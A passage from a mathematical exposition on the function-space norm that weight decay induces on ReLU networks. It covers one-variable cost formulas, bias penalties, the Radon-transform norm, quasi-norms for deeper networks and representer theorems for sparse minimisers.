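For one input, the variation norm has an explicit formula. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, define the cost of a function f as the smallest value of ½Σ(v_k² + w_k²) over the networks that compute it. The penalty leaves out the biases, and the network may also add an unpenalised constant to its output. For functions that no finite network computes exactly, they take the limit of the costs of closer and closer approximations. Their theorem is

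cost(f) = max( ∫|f″|, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ),

where f′(−∞) and f′(+∞) are the slopes far to the left and far to the right.

When f has kinks, ∫|f″| means the total variation of the slope, which is the total amount the slope rises and falls as x increases. A neuron v[wx − b]_+ contributes a kink at b/w, where the slope changes by v|w|. If all the kinks of a network are in different places, ∫|f″| therefore equals its path norm. The slope term |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| accounts for the straight-line part of f, which has no kinks.

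To prove the formula, rescale every neuron so that w is 1 or −1. The neurons are then right-facing, [x − t]_+, or left-facing, [t − x]_+, with a kink at t. Let r(t) and l(t) be the densities of their output weights, with point masses allowed. As x moves to the right past t, the right-facing neurons there switch on and add r(t) to the slope. The left-facing neurons switch off. Their slope was −l(t), so losing it also adds l(t). Hence

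f″(t) = r(t) + l(t).

The function f determines the combined weight at every kink, leaving only the split between the two directions free. Let d = r − l measure this split. Changing the split only adds a straight line to f, as with the mirrored pairs of neurons in the previous section.

The slopes at the two ends determine the total of d. Far to the right, only the right-facing neurons are active, so f′(+∞) = ∫r. Far to the left, f′(−∞) = −∫l. Adding these gives ∫d = f′(−∞) + f′(+∞). The mass at t is |r| + |l|, and because r = (f″ + d)/2 and l = (f″ − d)/2, it equals the larger of |f″| and |d|. The problem is therefore to minimise

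∫ max(|f″|, |d|) dt

over all d with the required total.

This integral is at least ∫|f″| and at least |∫d|, so the cost cannot be lower than the formula's value. If |∫d| is at most ∫|f″|, one can choose d proportional to |f″| with |d| ≤ |f″| everywhere, and the cost is ∫|f″|. If |∫d| is larger, one can give d a single sign, set |d| equal to |f″| everywhere, and then add the remaining mass at any point, which makes the cost |∫d|. Savarese and colleagues reach the same result with a Lagrange multiplier.

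Two details need care for functions with infinitely many kinks. Savarese and colleagues require an approximating network to stay within ε of f on the whole line, which is too strict for a function like log(1 + |x|). Its slope falls from 0 to −1, jumps to 1 and returns to 0, so the formula gives 4. But every finite network is a straight line far from the origin on each side, and log(1 + |x|) does not stay close to any straight line. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, instead require closeness only on the interval from −1/ε to 1/ε, which grows as ε shrinks. The second detail is that the integral over neurons can diverge. The smoothing function β prevented this, but subtracting from each neuron its value at x = 0 also works, and it does not change the penalty because the constant is unpenalised.

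### Three functions and their costs

A single neuron [x]_+ has slope 0 for x < 0 and slope 1 for x > 0. Both ∫|f″| and the slope term equal 1, so its penalty is 1.

The function f(x) = x has no kinks, so ∫|f″| = 0, but its end slopes add up to 2, so its penalty is 2. This agrees with the earlier calculation on the whole line, where [x]_+ − [−x]_+ was the representation with the smallest penalty.

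The triangle f(x) = [x]_+ − 2[x − 1]_+ + [x − 2]_+ has slopes 0, 1, −1 and 0. The slope changes by 1, −2 and 1 at the three kinks, so ∫|f″| = 4. Both end slopes are zero, so the penalty is also 4.

The slope term exceeds ∫|f″| only for functions whose slope never reaches or crosses zero. If the slope is zero somewhere, it must go from f′(−∞) to zero and then to f′(+∞), so ∫|f″| is at least |f′(−∞)| + |f′(+∞)|. For any function that levels off or turns around, the penalty is therefore exactly ∫|f″|. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, describe the slope term as relevant only in extreme cases, with very few data points or a very steep slope.

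### Absolute and squared curvature

As the corner of the tent showed earlier, a kink adds a finite amount to ∫|f″| but makes the spline penalty ∫(f″)² infinite. The absolute penalty permits kinks but does not favour them over smooth bends. The smooth function log(1 + e^x) has a slope that rises steadily from 0 to 1, so its penalty is 1, the same as for [x]_+. Two kinks of size ½ also have the same total penalty as one of size 1. In the example with three data points, the penalty was 3 for the arch and 2 for the tent because the arch's slope runs from 1.5 to −1.5 and the tent's from 1 to −1, not because the arch is smooth.

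Squeezing a function horizontally by a factor of 10 multiplies ∫|f″| by 10 but ∫(f″)² by 1,000. The sine wave sin(10πt) on [0, 1], whose squared penalty was about 487,000, has an absolute penalty of 200π, or about 628.

Some simple functions have infinite ∫|f″| on the whole line, such as x², whose slope grows without limit, and sin x, whose slope never stops rising and falling. Both have finite ∫|f″| on any bounded interval, but √x does not, even on [0, 1], because its slope is unbounded near zero. Knowing that ∫|f″| is finite tells us little about a trained network, because Giryes (2020), in *A function space analysis of finite neural networks*, shows that it is finite on a bounded interval for finite networks of any depth with bounded weights and common activations.

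### Free linear units and penalised biases

The formula depends on which parts of the network are penalised. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Willett and colleagues, 2019) adds one unpenalised linear unit to the network. Like the skip connection described earlier, this unit supplies the straight-line part of f without adding to the penalty, so the penalty is just ∫|f″|.

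A penalty that includes the biases charges more for kinks far from the origin. The rescaling argument now gives |v|√(w² + b²) as the smallest contribution of a neuron. If its kink is at p = b/w and changes the slope by Δ, this equals √(1 + p²)|Δ|. With a free linear unit and constant, Boursier and Flammarion prove that the cost of f is

∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx.

When weight decay includes the biases, it penalizes a kink at distance 3 from the origin √10 ≈ 3.2 times as much as one of the same size at the origin. With the smoothing function β = 1/(1 + b²) used by Bartolucci and colleagues, the factor is ten. Including the biases also removes the need for a smoothing function, because each neuron can be rescaled so that w² + b² = 1, which places all neurons on a circle. As a neuron's kink moves off to infinity, the neuron approaches either a constant or the zero function, and both limits are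 on the circle.

Without a free linear unit, penalising the biases gives a longer formula. Boursier and Flammarion's version needed a correction, and *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (Drabik, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) states the corrected one. It adds to the weighted kinks the smallest penalty for building the remaining straight line, after choosing how to split each kink between left- and right-facing neurons. A line ax + c has penalty 2√(a² + c²) if |a| ≥ √3|c|, in which case a pair of opposite neurons builds the whole line. Otherwise, using a separate constant neuron for part of c gives a smaller penalty, √3|a| + |c|. The penalty for x + 1 is 1 + √3 ≈ 2.73, compared with 2√2 ≈ 2.83 for the pair [x + 1]_+ − [−x − 1]_+.

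The four conventions give these costs on the real line:

| Function | Biases unpenalised | Biases unpenalised, free linear unit | Biases penalised | Biases penalised, free linear unit and constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x + 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.73 | 0 |
| [x]_+ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangle with kinks at 0, 1, 2 | 4 | 4 | 6.06 | 6.06 |
| Triangle with kinks at −1, 0, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4.83 | 4.83 |

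Moving the triangle changes its penalty only if the penalty includes the biases. The free linear unit affects the penalty of straight lines but not of the triangle. Drabik and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers of points on a line. If the labels switch at least three times, any function that classifies every point correctly has the same penalty with or without the free unit, whether or not the penalty includes the biases.

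Boursier and Flammarion argue that a norm that penalises the biases may describe training better, even when weight decay leaves them out, because gradient updates treat biases and weights alike. Whether the biases are penalised also affects which of the functions that fit the data have the smallest norm.

### Bounded intervals

The data lie in a bounded interval, and the function's values outside it do not affect the fit, so the penalty on an interval is the smallest penalty of any extension to the whole line. For example, f(x) = x on [−1, 1] can be extended with slope ½ on both sides. The slope then changes by ½ at each end of the interval, so ∫|f″| = 1, and the end slopes also add up to 1. The penalty on the interval is 1, as the duality argument showed earlier, which is half the penalty of f(x) = x on the whole line.

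The same idea works for any function when the biases are unpenalised. Let V be the total slope change inside the interval and E the absolute value of the sum of the slopes at its two ends. If E is at most V, the straight extension is best and the cost is V. If E is larger, flattening the extension by a total amount s raises the slope change to V + s and lowers the slope term to E − s. The cost is the larger of these two, so it is smallest when they are equal, at s = (E − V)/2, which gives a cost of (V + E)/2.

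*Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) treats bounded domains with an unpenalized linear unit and keeps all kinks inside the domain. This loses no generality, because a neuron with its kink outside the interval is a straight line on the data, so the linear unit can replace it.

### Other activations

Weight decay acts as an ℓ1 penalty because the ReLU is homogeneous of degree 1, meaning that multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope instead of zero for negative inputs, shares this property. If that slope is 0.1, a neuron with unit weights changes slope by 0.9 at its kink, so if the linear unit is unpenalized, the penalty is ∫|f″|/0.9.

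For the powers σ(t) = [t]_+^m, multiplying w and b by γ and dividing v by γ^m leaves the neuron's output unchanged. The product |v|‖w‖^m also stays the same, and the minimum of ½(v² + ‖w‖²) is proportional to this product raised to the power 2/(m + 1). For m = 2 the power is ⅔, so the penalty on output weights favours few neurons even more strongly than an ℓ1 penalty. Weight decay then no longer matches the variation norm, which, according to *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026), corresponds in one variable to the total variation of the m-th derivative of f. Penalising ½(v² + ‖w‖^(2m)) instead would give an ℓ1 penalty.

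The threshold activation, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, corresponds to m = 0 and a power of 2. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) proves that weight decay then reduces to a penalty on the output weights, because the input weights can shrink towards zero without changing the function. For a shallow network with one output, this penalty is ½Σv_k². Replacing one neuron with n copies that each have output weight v/n divides its penalty by n, so the penalty can be made arbitrarily small in a network of unlimited width. With ReLU neurons, n copies with both weights divided by √n have the same total penalty as the original.

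## The norm for functions of several variables, and what depth changes

For a function of one variable, the second derivative gives the position and size of every kink, and the variation norm follows from it. With several inputs, a ReLU neuron v[w·x − b]_+ bends along the hyperplane w·x = b, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. The hyperplanes of different neurons cross, so the curvature of the function at a point is the sum of contributions from every neuron whose hyperplane passes through that point. Computing the norm requires recovering the weight on each hyperplane from these sums. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* does this with the Radon transform, which computed tomography uses to reconstruct images from X-rays.

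### Recovering the neurons from the function

The Radon transform of f is

Rf(w, b) = ∫ f(x) dx over the hyperplane w·x = b,

where w is a vector of length 1 and b is the signed distance of the hyperplane from the origin. In a CT scan, f is the density of the tissue, and each X-ray measures one such integral.

Consider an infinitely wide network whose input weights have length 1 and whose output weights have a smooth density α(w, b). The Laplacian Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f along the d axes. For a single neuron it is zero away from the hyperplane and concentrated on it with strength v. Adding up the neurons gives

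Δf(x) = ∫ α(w, w·x) dw,

where the integral runs over all directions w, because the hyperplane through x with direction w has offset w·x. The Laplacian at x is therefore the total weight of the hyperplanes through x. Tomography has a formula that inverts this operation when α is even, meaning that it gives the same weight to (w, b) and (−w, −b). In odd dimensions, the formula shows that α equals γ_d ∂_b^{d+1} Rf up to sign, with γ_d = 1/(2(2π)^{d−1}). The total mass of the network is then

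‖f‖_R = γ_d ∫∫ |∂_b^{d+1} Rf(w, b)| db dw.

To evaluate the norm of a function f of d variables, one integrates f over parallel hyperplanes, differentiates the result d + 1 times with respect to the hyperplane's position, and integrates the absolute value over all positions and directions.

The unpenalised linear unit allows us to consider only even densities. As with the skip connection described earlier, we can then split each weight equally between a neuron and its mirror image without increasing the penalty. Only one even measure represents f, and it has the smallest possible mass.

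With one input, the formula reduces to the one in the previous section. The hyperplane w·x = b is then the single point x = wb, with w = 1 or −1, so Rf(w, b) = f(wb). The derivative has order d + 1 = 2. Each of the two directions contributes ∫|f″|, and multiplying their sum by γ_1 = ½ gives ∫|f″|.

The formula holds in the classical sense if d is odd and both f and Δ^{(d+1)/2}f have finite integrals of their absolute values. If d is even, one must also apply a Hilbert transform in b, a filter that turns a point mass at b₀ into a multiple of 1/(b − b₀). Networks of finite width never meet these conditions unless they are zero, since a ReLU neuron grows without limit and its integrals over most hyperplanes diverge. The remedy is duality, which moves the derivatives and integrals from f onto a test function ψ(w, b), much as integration by parts does. The definition becomes

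‖f‖_R = sup −γ_d ∫ f(x) (−Δ)^{(d+1)/2} R*ψ(x) dx,

where R*ψ(x) = ∫ ψ(w, w·x) dw and the supremum is over smooth, even, rapidly decaying ψ with |ψ| ≤ 1. For a finite network with input weights of length 1, the expression after "sup" equals Σ v_k ψ(w_k, b_k). If no two neurons share a hyperplane, one can choose ψ to equal the sign of v_k at each of them, and the result is Σ|v_k|. This definition gives the exact cost of every function. The cost can be finite only if f is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded.

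The norm has no equally simple formula if the network lacks a free linear unit. Let g be the average gradient of f over a very large sphere. The norm without this unit lies between max(‖f‖_R, 2‖g‖) and ‖f‖_R + 2‖g‖. With one input it always equals the lower bound, which is the formula of Savarese and colleagues. With two inputs, f(x, y) = |x| + y reaches the upper bound. The two neurons that make |x| contribute 2 to the norm, and splitting their weights differently between left- and right-facing neurons can only add a slope in the x direction. The slope in y needs its own pair of neurons, which contributes another 2.

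### Bumps and smooth functions

In three dimensions, the bump f(x) = (1 − ‖x‖²)² inside the unit ball, with f = 0 outside, has norm 32(1 + 1/√5), or about 46.3. A plane at signed distance b from the centre, with |b| < 1, cuts the ball in a disc, and the integral of f over this disc is π(1 − b²)³/3. The fourth derivative of this integral in b is 24π(1 − 5b²), and its third derivative jumps by 16π at b = ±1, where the plane leaves the ball. For each direction, the integral of the absolute value of the fourth derivative over −1 < b < 1, plus the two jumps, is 64π(1 + 1/√5). Multiplying by the area of the unit sphere, 4π, and by γ_3 = 1/(8π²) gives the norm.

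Shrinking a bump to radius ε without changing its height multiplies the norm by 1/ε. The integrals over hyperplanes shrink by a factor of ε^(d−1), the d + 1 derivatives contribute a factor of ε^(−(d+1)), and the range of b shrinks by a factor of ε. If the formula had only d derivatives, the norm of a bump would not depend on its radius. With fewer, the norm would fall to zero as the bump narrowed, and one could fit any data set with a norm close to zero by placing a narrow bump on each point.

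A function must also be smoother in higher dimensions to have finite norm. For odd d, a function of d variables has finite norm if it and all its derivatives up to order d + 1 are absolutely integrable. For odd d ≥ 3, the bump (1 − ‖x‖²)^k has finite norm exactly when k ≥ (d + 1)/2, so the bump with k = 2 has norm 46.3 in three dimensions and infinite norm in five. Raising k with the dimension keeps the norm moderate, between d(d + 5) and 2d(d + 5) for k = (d + 1)/2 + 2.

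This condition on derivatives is sufficient but not necessary. A single neuron has no first derivative on its hyperplane, yet its norm is 1 for any number of inputs. More generally, a function g(w·x) that varies in only one direction has norm ∫|g″| in any dimension, because all its neurons share the direction w. Ongie and Parhi use the statistician David Donoho's term "mixed variation" for the general pattern, in which the irregular functions in the space are those that vary in only a few directions.

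### Creases that stop

The graph of a shallow ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet along creases, and each crease extends along a whole hyperplane. In two or more dimensions, a piecewise linear function that is zero outside a bounded region, such as a pyramid on a flat plain, has creases that end, so its norm is infinite.

With two inputs, the reason follows from the formula, which applies a Hilbert transform to the third derivative of Rf because d = 2 is even. The transform turns a point mass at b₀ into a multiple of 1/(b − b₀), whose absolute value has an infinite integral. The norm is therefore finite only if the third derivative has no point masses for almost every direction w. The second derivative of Rf is the integral of Δf over the line w·x = b. As b changes, each crease adds a constant to this integral while the line crosses it and nothing otherwise, so the third derivative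 contains two opposite point masses, one for each end of the crease. At a corner where several creases meet, these masses depend on the angles between the creases and the line. They cancel for every direction only if each crease continues straight through the corner with the same bend. In a function with bounded support, this must fail at some corner.

*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* studies how fast the Fourier transform decays to prove that, in any dimension d ≥ 2, the norm is infinite for two kinds of piecewise linear functions with bounded support. The first kind has a crease that is not parallel to any other. The second is concave or convex on its support and has an inner crease that is not parallel to the outer edges. Almost any small change to a piecewise linear function with bounded support makes it the first kind. The paper also conjectures that a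 continuous piecewise linear function has finite norm only if a finite shallow network computes it exactly, and Ongie and Parhi report that this is now a theorem. In two or more dimensions, the only finite shallow network with bounded support is the zero function, so the norm is infinite for every other continuous piecewise linear function with bounded support, without the extra conditions on creases.

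Although the pyramid has infinite norm, a shallow network of finite norm can interpolate any finite sample of it. The smallest norm needed grows without limit as the sample fills the plane.

### No kernel gives this norm

The norm of every Hilbert space satisfies the parallelogram law,

‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖².

Let f and g be two ReLU neurons with output weight 1, input weights of length 1 and different hyperplanes. Each has norm 1, and both f + g and f − g have norm 2. Then ‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² is 8, while 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖² is 4. This violates the parallelogram law, so no RKHS has ‖f‖_R as its norm or seminorm. The earlier result of Spek and colleagues on unions of Hilbert spaces is compatible with this because the kernel in their result depends on the function.

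### A norm in place of a seminorm

‖f‖_R is zero for every affine function, so it is only a seminorm. Bartolucci and colleagues obtain a true norm by also penalizing the affine part. They start from the integral RKBS with a smoothing function β and split each function, as described earlier, into a part built from even measures and an affine part built from odd measures, which give mirrored neurons opposite masses. The norm of the even part is given by the Radon formula with the weight 1/β(w, b) inside the integral, and the norm of the affine part is the smallest mass of an odd measure that represents it.

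The sum of these two norms is at least ‖f‖ and at most 2‖f‖. With β = 1/(1 + b²), the function [x]_+ on the real line reaches the upper bound. It is the sum of |x|/2 and x/2, which each have norm 1, but its own norm is also 1 because adding the two measures partly cancels the weights of the mirrored neurons. The Radon formula alone gives ‖f‖ if f has no affine part, but it is zero for an affine function such as f(x) = x, whose norm is not zero.

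A true norm simplifies the proof that minimisers exist, because the proof no longer has to treat nonzero functions with zero seminorm separately. The minimisers are also networks without an added affine term. However, the seminorm better describes ordinary weight decay with unpenalised biases and a skip connection, because weight decay does not include the factor 1/β.

### A finite cost with one more layer

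The pyramid f(x, y) = [1 − |x| − |y|]_+ has infinite norm as a shallow network, but a network with two hidden layers computes it with five neurons. The first hidden layer contains [x]_+, [−x]_+, [y]_+ and [−y]_+, which add up to |x| + |y|. The single neuron in the second layer subtracts this sum from 1 and applies the ReLU. All nine nonzero weights are 1 or −1, so the sum of their squares is 9.

Most earlier results on the benefits of depth concern the number of neurons, and in those results a shallow network can match a deeper one by being much wider. Extra width does not help here, because as shallow networks approximate the pyramid more closely on larger regions, the total size of their weights grows without limit.

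Ongie and Parhi cite a construction by which networks with two hidden layers compute every continuous piecewise linear function of up to 11 variables. All of these functions therefore have finite cost with two hidden layers, but with one hidden layer the cost is finite only for those that a finite-width network can compute.

### Why the triangle inequality fails

To study depth, Ongie and Parhi consider ReLU networks with L weight matrices W_1, ..., W_L, so a shallow network has L = 2. They define cost_L(f) as the smallest value of (1/L) Σ‖W_ℓ‖² over all networks that compute f, where ‖W_ℓ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W_ℓ. The cost does not include the biases, and f may be a limit of networks, as before. For L = 2 this is the usual weight decay penalty.

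Running two networks side by side and adding their outputs gives a network for f + g, so cost_L(f + g) ≤ cost_L(f) + cost_L(g). To double a function, one can multiply every weight matrix by 2^(1/L) and adjust the biases, which multiplies the cost by 2^(2/L). A norm must double when the function doubles, so the natural candidate is Q(f) = cost_L(f)^(L/2).

Q need not satisfy the triangle inequality, however. The two properties only give

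Q(f + g)^(2/L) ≤ Q(f)^(2/L) + Q(g)^(2/L).

With L = 3 and Q(f) = Q(g) = 1, this allows Q(f + g) to be as large as 2√2, whereas the triangle inequality would limit it to 2. A function that satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a constant factor is called a quasi-norm, or a quasi-seminorm if it can be zero for nonzero functions. Here the factor is 2^(L/2−1), which is 1 for shallow networks and grows with depth.

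Networks without activations show that the factor can be necessary. They compute linear maps, and the smallest cost of a linear map A is known to be Σ σ_i^(2/L), where the singular values σ_i are the factors by which A stretches space in perpendicular directions. The map that keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero has singular values 1 and 0, so its cost is 1 at every depth, and the same holds for the map that keeps only the second coordinate. The average of these two maps has singular values ½ and ½, so its cost is 2^(1−2/L). This is 1 for L = 2, 1.26 for L = 3 and 1.41 for L = 4, and it approaches 2, the rank of the average, as L grows. The network needs a separate path through every layer for each coordinate, and for L > 2, halving a path's output reduces its cost by less than half.

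Ongie and Parhi prove that ReLU networks behave in the same way. Their functions are ([x₁ + 1]_+, 0) and (0, [x₂ + 1]_+), up to a shift and a change of scale in the inputs. Each has cost 1. Near the origin both neurons are active, so the derivative of the average has singular values ½ and ½ there. At almost every point, the derivative of a ReLU network is a product of its weight matrices and diagonal matrices whose 0 and 1 entries show which neurons are active. From this they derive that the product of the derivative's two largest singular values is at most (cost_L(f)/2)^L. For the average this product is ¼ near the origin, so the cost is at least 2^(1−2/L), the same as for the linear maps. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol Pro produced the initial proof that the triangle inequality fails, and Ongie and Parhi then rewrote it.

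The set of functions with Q(f) ≤ 1 is therefore not convex, since it contains both functions but not their average. For shallow networks, the average of two interpolants of smallest norm is always another one. For deeper networks, Q can be larger for the average than for either interpolant, so weight decay can favour one of two solutions over any weighted average of them. In the linear example, weight decay favours low-rank maps.

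This proof requires L > 2, at least two inputs and at least two outputs. With a single output, the derivative has only one nonzero singular value, so the argument does not apply. Q is still a quasi-seminorm in that case, but it might also satisfy the triangle inequality.

Shallow networks with several outputs still have a true seminorm, and the results for one output have close analogues, so having several outputs does not cause the failure by itself. Weight decay penalizes a neuron according to the length of its vector of output weights. A neuron with input weights of length 1 and output weights 3 and 4 therefore adds 5 to the penalty, compared with 7 for two single-output networks that each contain a copy of it, so the total penalty is smaller when outputs use the same neurons.

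### What survives in deeper networks

Many results for shallow networks do not depend on convexity. The slope of a network is at most the product of the sizes of its weight matrices, and therefore at most Q(f). If x₀ is a fixed reference point, then

‖f(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(x₀)‖ + Q(f)‖x − x₀‖,

so evaluation at each point is continuous, as the definition of an RKBS requires. The space is also complete if one adds the value at x₀ to the quasi-norm. It therefore lacks only the triangle inequality, and the term for such a space is quasi-Banach.

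For N training points, the loss plus λ cost_L(f) still has a minimiser over the whole space that is a network with at most N² neurons in each hidden layer. The argument compresses one hidden layer at a time. It fixes the activations that enter the layer on the training data and the sums that the next layer receives from it, then looks for the lowest-cost set of neurons that produces the same sums. This is an ℓ1-type problem with a solution that has at most r₁r₂ neurons, where r₁ and r₂ are the ranks of two matrices with N columns, so neither exceeds N. In a shallow network with one output, the second matrix has a single row, so r₂ is at most 1 and the bound drops to N neurons.

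For shallow networks, Spek and colleagues give a duality formula that expresses the norm as a maximum of ∫ f dρ over measures ρ on the data. Such a formula makes the unit ball an intersection of half-spaces, which is always convex, so the formula cannot hold where the unit ball is nonconvex.

Several groups have instead built function spaces for deep networks that have a true norm. In 2024, the group that constructed an RKBS for shallow networks proposed a neural RKBS for deep ones, with its own representer theorem. The theorem's bound on width grows like N^L, and the norm does not come from weight decay. A later construction, reproducing kernel chains, needs only N neurons per layer. In the comparison by Ongie and Parhi, every space with a true norm departs from the standard architecture, for example by adding linear layers, replacing layers with kernel constructions or not letting neurons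 share the layer below them. Function spaces for deep networks can therefore have a norm, but these spaces do not describe what weight decay does to a standard deep network.

The spaces that weight decay produces grow with depth. A network can pass its output through one more layer unchanged, using t = [t]_+ − [−t]_+, which for one output gives

cost_{L+1}(f) ≤ (2L cost_L(f) + 2)/(L + 1).

The pyramid shows that the space for L = 3 is strictly larger than the space for L = 2 when there are at least two inputs. Nobody has shown whether the spaces keep growing beyond L = 3, whether they eventually contain every Lipschitz function, or whether some true norm stays within constant factors of the quasi-norm at each depth. If such a norm exists, the deep spaces contain the same functions as ordinary Banach spaces, but weight decay would still penalise those functions by a different, nonconvex measure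 of size.

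## Which functions have the smallest norm

Penalising the variation norm gives a fitting problem over infinitely many neurons. The representer theorem for integral RKBSs shows that this problem nevertheless has a solution that is a network of at most N neurons, where N is the number of data points.

Bartolucci and colleagues prove the theorem for the problem of minimising

(1/N) Σ_i L(y_i, f(x_i)) + ‖f‖,

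where L is the loss on one example and ‖f‖ is the variation norm. They assume that the loss is convex in the prediction and grows without limit as the prediction goes to +∞ or −∞. They also assume, as described earlier, that the product of the neuron and β vanishes at infinity. Some minimiser then has the form Σ_k v_k σ(w_k·x − b_k) with at most N terms.

### Why N neurons are enough

The norm of f is the smallest total mass of any measure that represents f, so one can minimise over measures with total mass as the penalty.

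The first step is to show that a minimising measure exists. Take a sequence of measures whose objective values approach the infimum. Their masses stay bounded because the objective includes the mass. Balls of measures are weak* compact, so a subsequence converges weak* to a measure μ, meaning that the integral of every continuous function vanishing at infinity converges to its integral against μ. The prediction at a data point is such an integral, so the predictions converge. The mass of μ is at most the limit inferior of the masses, so μ is a minimiser.

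This step fails for β = 1/(1 + |b|), which decays too slowly. A unit mass on the neuron with w = 1 and b = −k gives the function (x + k)/(1 + k) for x ≥ −k. As k grows, this function tends to 1 at every x, but the measures converge to zero, so the limit measure does not represent the limit function.

The second step identifies the extreme points of the unit ball of measures. If a measure of mass 1 has some of its mass on each of two disjoint sets of neurons, it is a weighted average of its two parts, each rescaled to mass 1, so it is not an extreme point. The extreme points are the measures that put mass 1 or −1 on a single neuron.

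The third step bounds the number of neurons needed. The outputs of one neuron at the N data points, including the factor β, form a point in N-dimensional space. Let C be the convex hull of these points, taken over all neurons, and their negatives. It contains the predictions of every measure of mass at most 1. If the minimiser has mass m and predictions p, then p/m lies on the boundary of C, because otherwise a measure of smaller mass would give the same predictions. A boundary point lies on a face of dimension at most N − 1. By Carathéodory's theorem, a point in a convex hull in D dimensions is a weighted average of at most D + 1 of the original points. Since D is at most N − 1 here, N neurons are enough to produce the predictions p.

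### Successive versions of the theorem

Rosset and co-authors (2007) proved an early result of this kind for bounded features by extending Carathéodory's theorem to positive measures. Their bound was N + 1, which the counting argument gives without the remark about the boundary. Bartolucci and colleagues point out that similar results on recovering measures from finitely many observations are older still. Parhi and Nowak (2021) proved a version for ReLU networks in which the minimiser includes an extra affine term. The true norm of Bartolucci and colleagues makes this term unnecessary, and their theorem also allows any continuous activation that has a suitable β.

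Ongie and Parhi prove a version for any family of functions κ(x, ξ) that satisfies their density condition and changes with x at a bounded rate. Their loss can be infinite for some predictions, which covers exact interpolation. It also does not have to be convex, because one can take any minimiser, fix its N predictions, and look for the smallest measure that produces them, which is a convex problem whatever the loss. They use the same argument to obtain sparse wavelet expansions, so the sparsity comes from the ℓ1-type penalty and does not depend on the features being neurons.

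For ReLU networks with a free affine term, the general theorem applies to the corrected neurons described earlier. The result also requires the data to determine the affine part, meaning that the only affine function equal to zero at every data point is the zero function. This condition fails, for example, when data points in a plane all lie on one line.

### Comparison with the kernel theorem

The kernel theorem holds because the remainder perpendicular to the kernel functions at the data only adds to the norm. Bartolucci and colleagues show that part of this argument carries over to measures. The measures whose functions are zero at every data point form a closed subspace V, and a complement of dimension at most N accounts for all the possible predictions. But perpendicularity is not defined for total mass, and adding an element of V to a measure can reduce its mass. So one still has to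 search the infinite-dimensional space V for the best element to add.

As a result, the neurons in the minimiser need not be placed at the data. Bartolucci and colleagues note that this is true even when the features are kernel functions centred at points of the input space. For example, to fit the data points (0, 1) and (1, 1) with bumps exp(−(x − c)²), bumps centred at 0 and 1 need a coefficient of 0.73 each, a total of 1.46. A single bump centred at 0.5 fits both points with a coefficient of 1.28, and by the duality argument no smaller total is possible. The minimum-norm interpolant in the RKHS with the same kernel uses the two bumps at 0 and 1.

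The finite problem is harder than the kernel one because it is not convex and its unknowns include every w_k and b_k as well as the coefficients. Bartolucci and colleagues therefore describe the theorem's value as conceptual. The theorem bounds the width a network needs but gives no method for finding the neurons.

### From the best weights to the best function

Ongie and Parhi relate this theorem about functions to training, which adjusts weights. They consider ReLU networks with at least N neurons, a free affine term, and weight decay on the input and output weights, and prove that any global minimum of the penalised training problem computes a function that solves the function-space problem.

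The proof shows that the training problem and the function-space problem have the same minimum value. The weight decay penalty is at least the norm of the function that the weights compute, so the training objective is never below the function-space minimum. The representer theorem gives a function-space minimiser with at most N neurons whose path norm equals its function-space norm. Balancing each neuron makes the weight decay penalty equal to this norm, so the training objective reaches the function-space minimum. Any weights that reach this minimum compute a function-space minimiser, because the function-space objective of their function is at most their training objective.

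The network needs at least N neurons because a narrower one may not be able to compute any minimiser. A wider network at a global minimum may have more than N active neurons, since splitting a neuron into equal copies leaves the penalty unchanged. Having enough neurons does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum.

### Joining the dots

With one input, a free affine term and unpenalised biases, the seminorm is ∫|f″|, and we can find every function that minimises it while passing through the data. Order the points from left to right and let δ_i be the slope of the line from point i to point i + 1.

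Any function f through the points has average slope δ_i on that interval, so its slope is at least δ_i somewhere on the interval and at most δ_i somewhere on it. The slope of f must therefore get at least as high as each peak in the sequence δ_1, δ_2, ... and at least as low as each trough, so its total variation is at least Σ|δ_{i+1} − δ_i|. The piecewise linear function that joins the points attains this bound, because its slope changes by δ_{i+1} − δ_i at each interior point, so it is always a minimiser.

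The function that joins the data points with straight lines is often not the only one with the smallest norm. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), the slopes between neighbouring points are 0, 1 and 2, so the smallest norm is 2. The function that joins them with straight lines has kinks of size 1 at x = 1 and x = 2. The single neuron 2[x − 1.5]_+ also passes through all four points and has one kink of size 2. A third minimiser is zero up to x = 1, equals (x − 1)² between 1 and 2, and continues as the line 2x − 3. Its slope rises steadily from 0 to 2, so its norm is also 2, but only an infinitely wide network computes it exactly.

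The representer theorem is consistent with all three because it guarantees only that some minimiser is sparse. The average of two minimisers can have more kinks than either. For example, averaging the joined dots and the single neuron gives kinks at 1, 1.5 and 2.

The minimisers for these four points differ only between x = 1 and x = 2. For general data, they can differ only on intervals whose slope δ_i lies strictly between the slopes of the two neighbouring intervals. On all other intervals, every minimiser is a straight line. The three points of the tent have no such interval, so the tent is the only minimiser.

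A small positive λ changes the fitted values but does not remove the ambiguity. With squared error, all minimisers make the same predictions at the data points, because averaging two minimisers that disagreed there would lower the loss. The analysis above applies to these predictions in place of the labels.

### How a penalty on the biases breaks the tie

If weight decay includes the biases, the cost becomes ∫√(1 + x²)|f″|, and the three functions no longer have the same cost. The smoothing function β = 1/(1 + b²) gives the same ranking as this cost.

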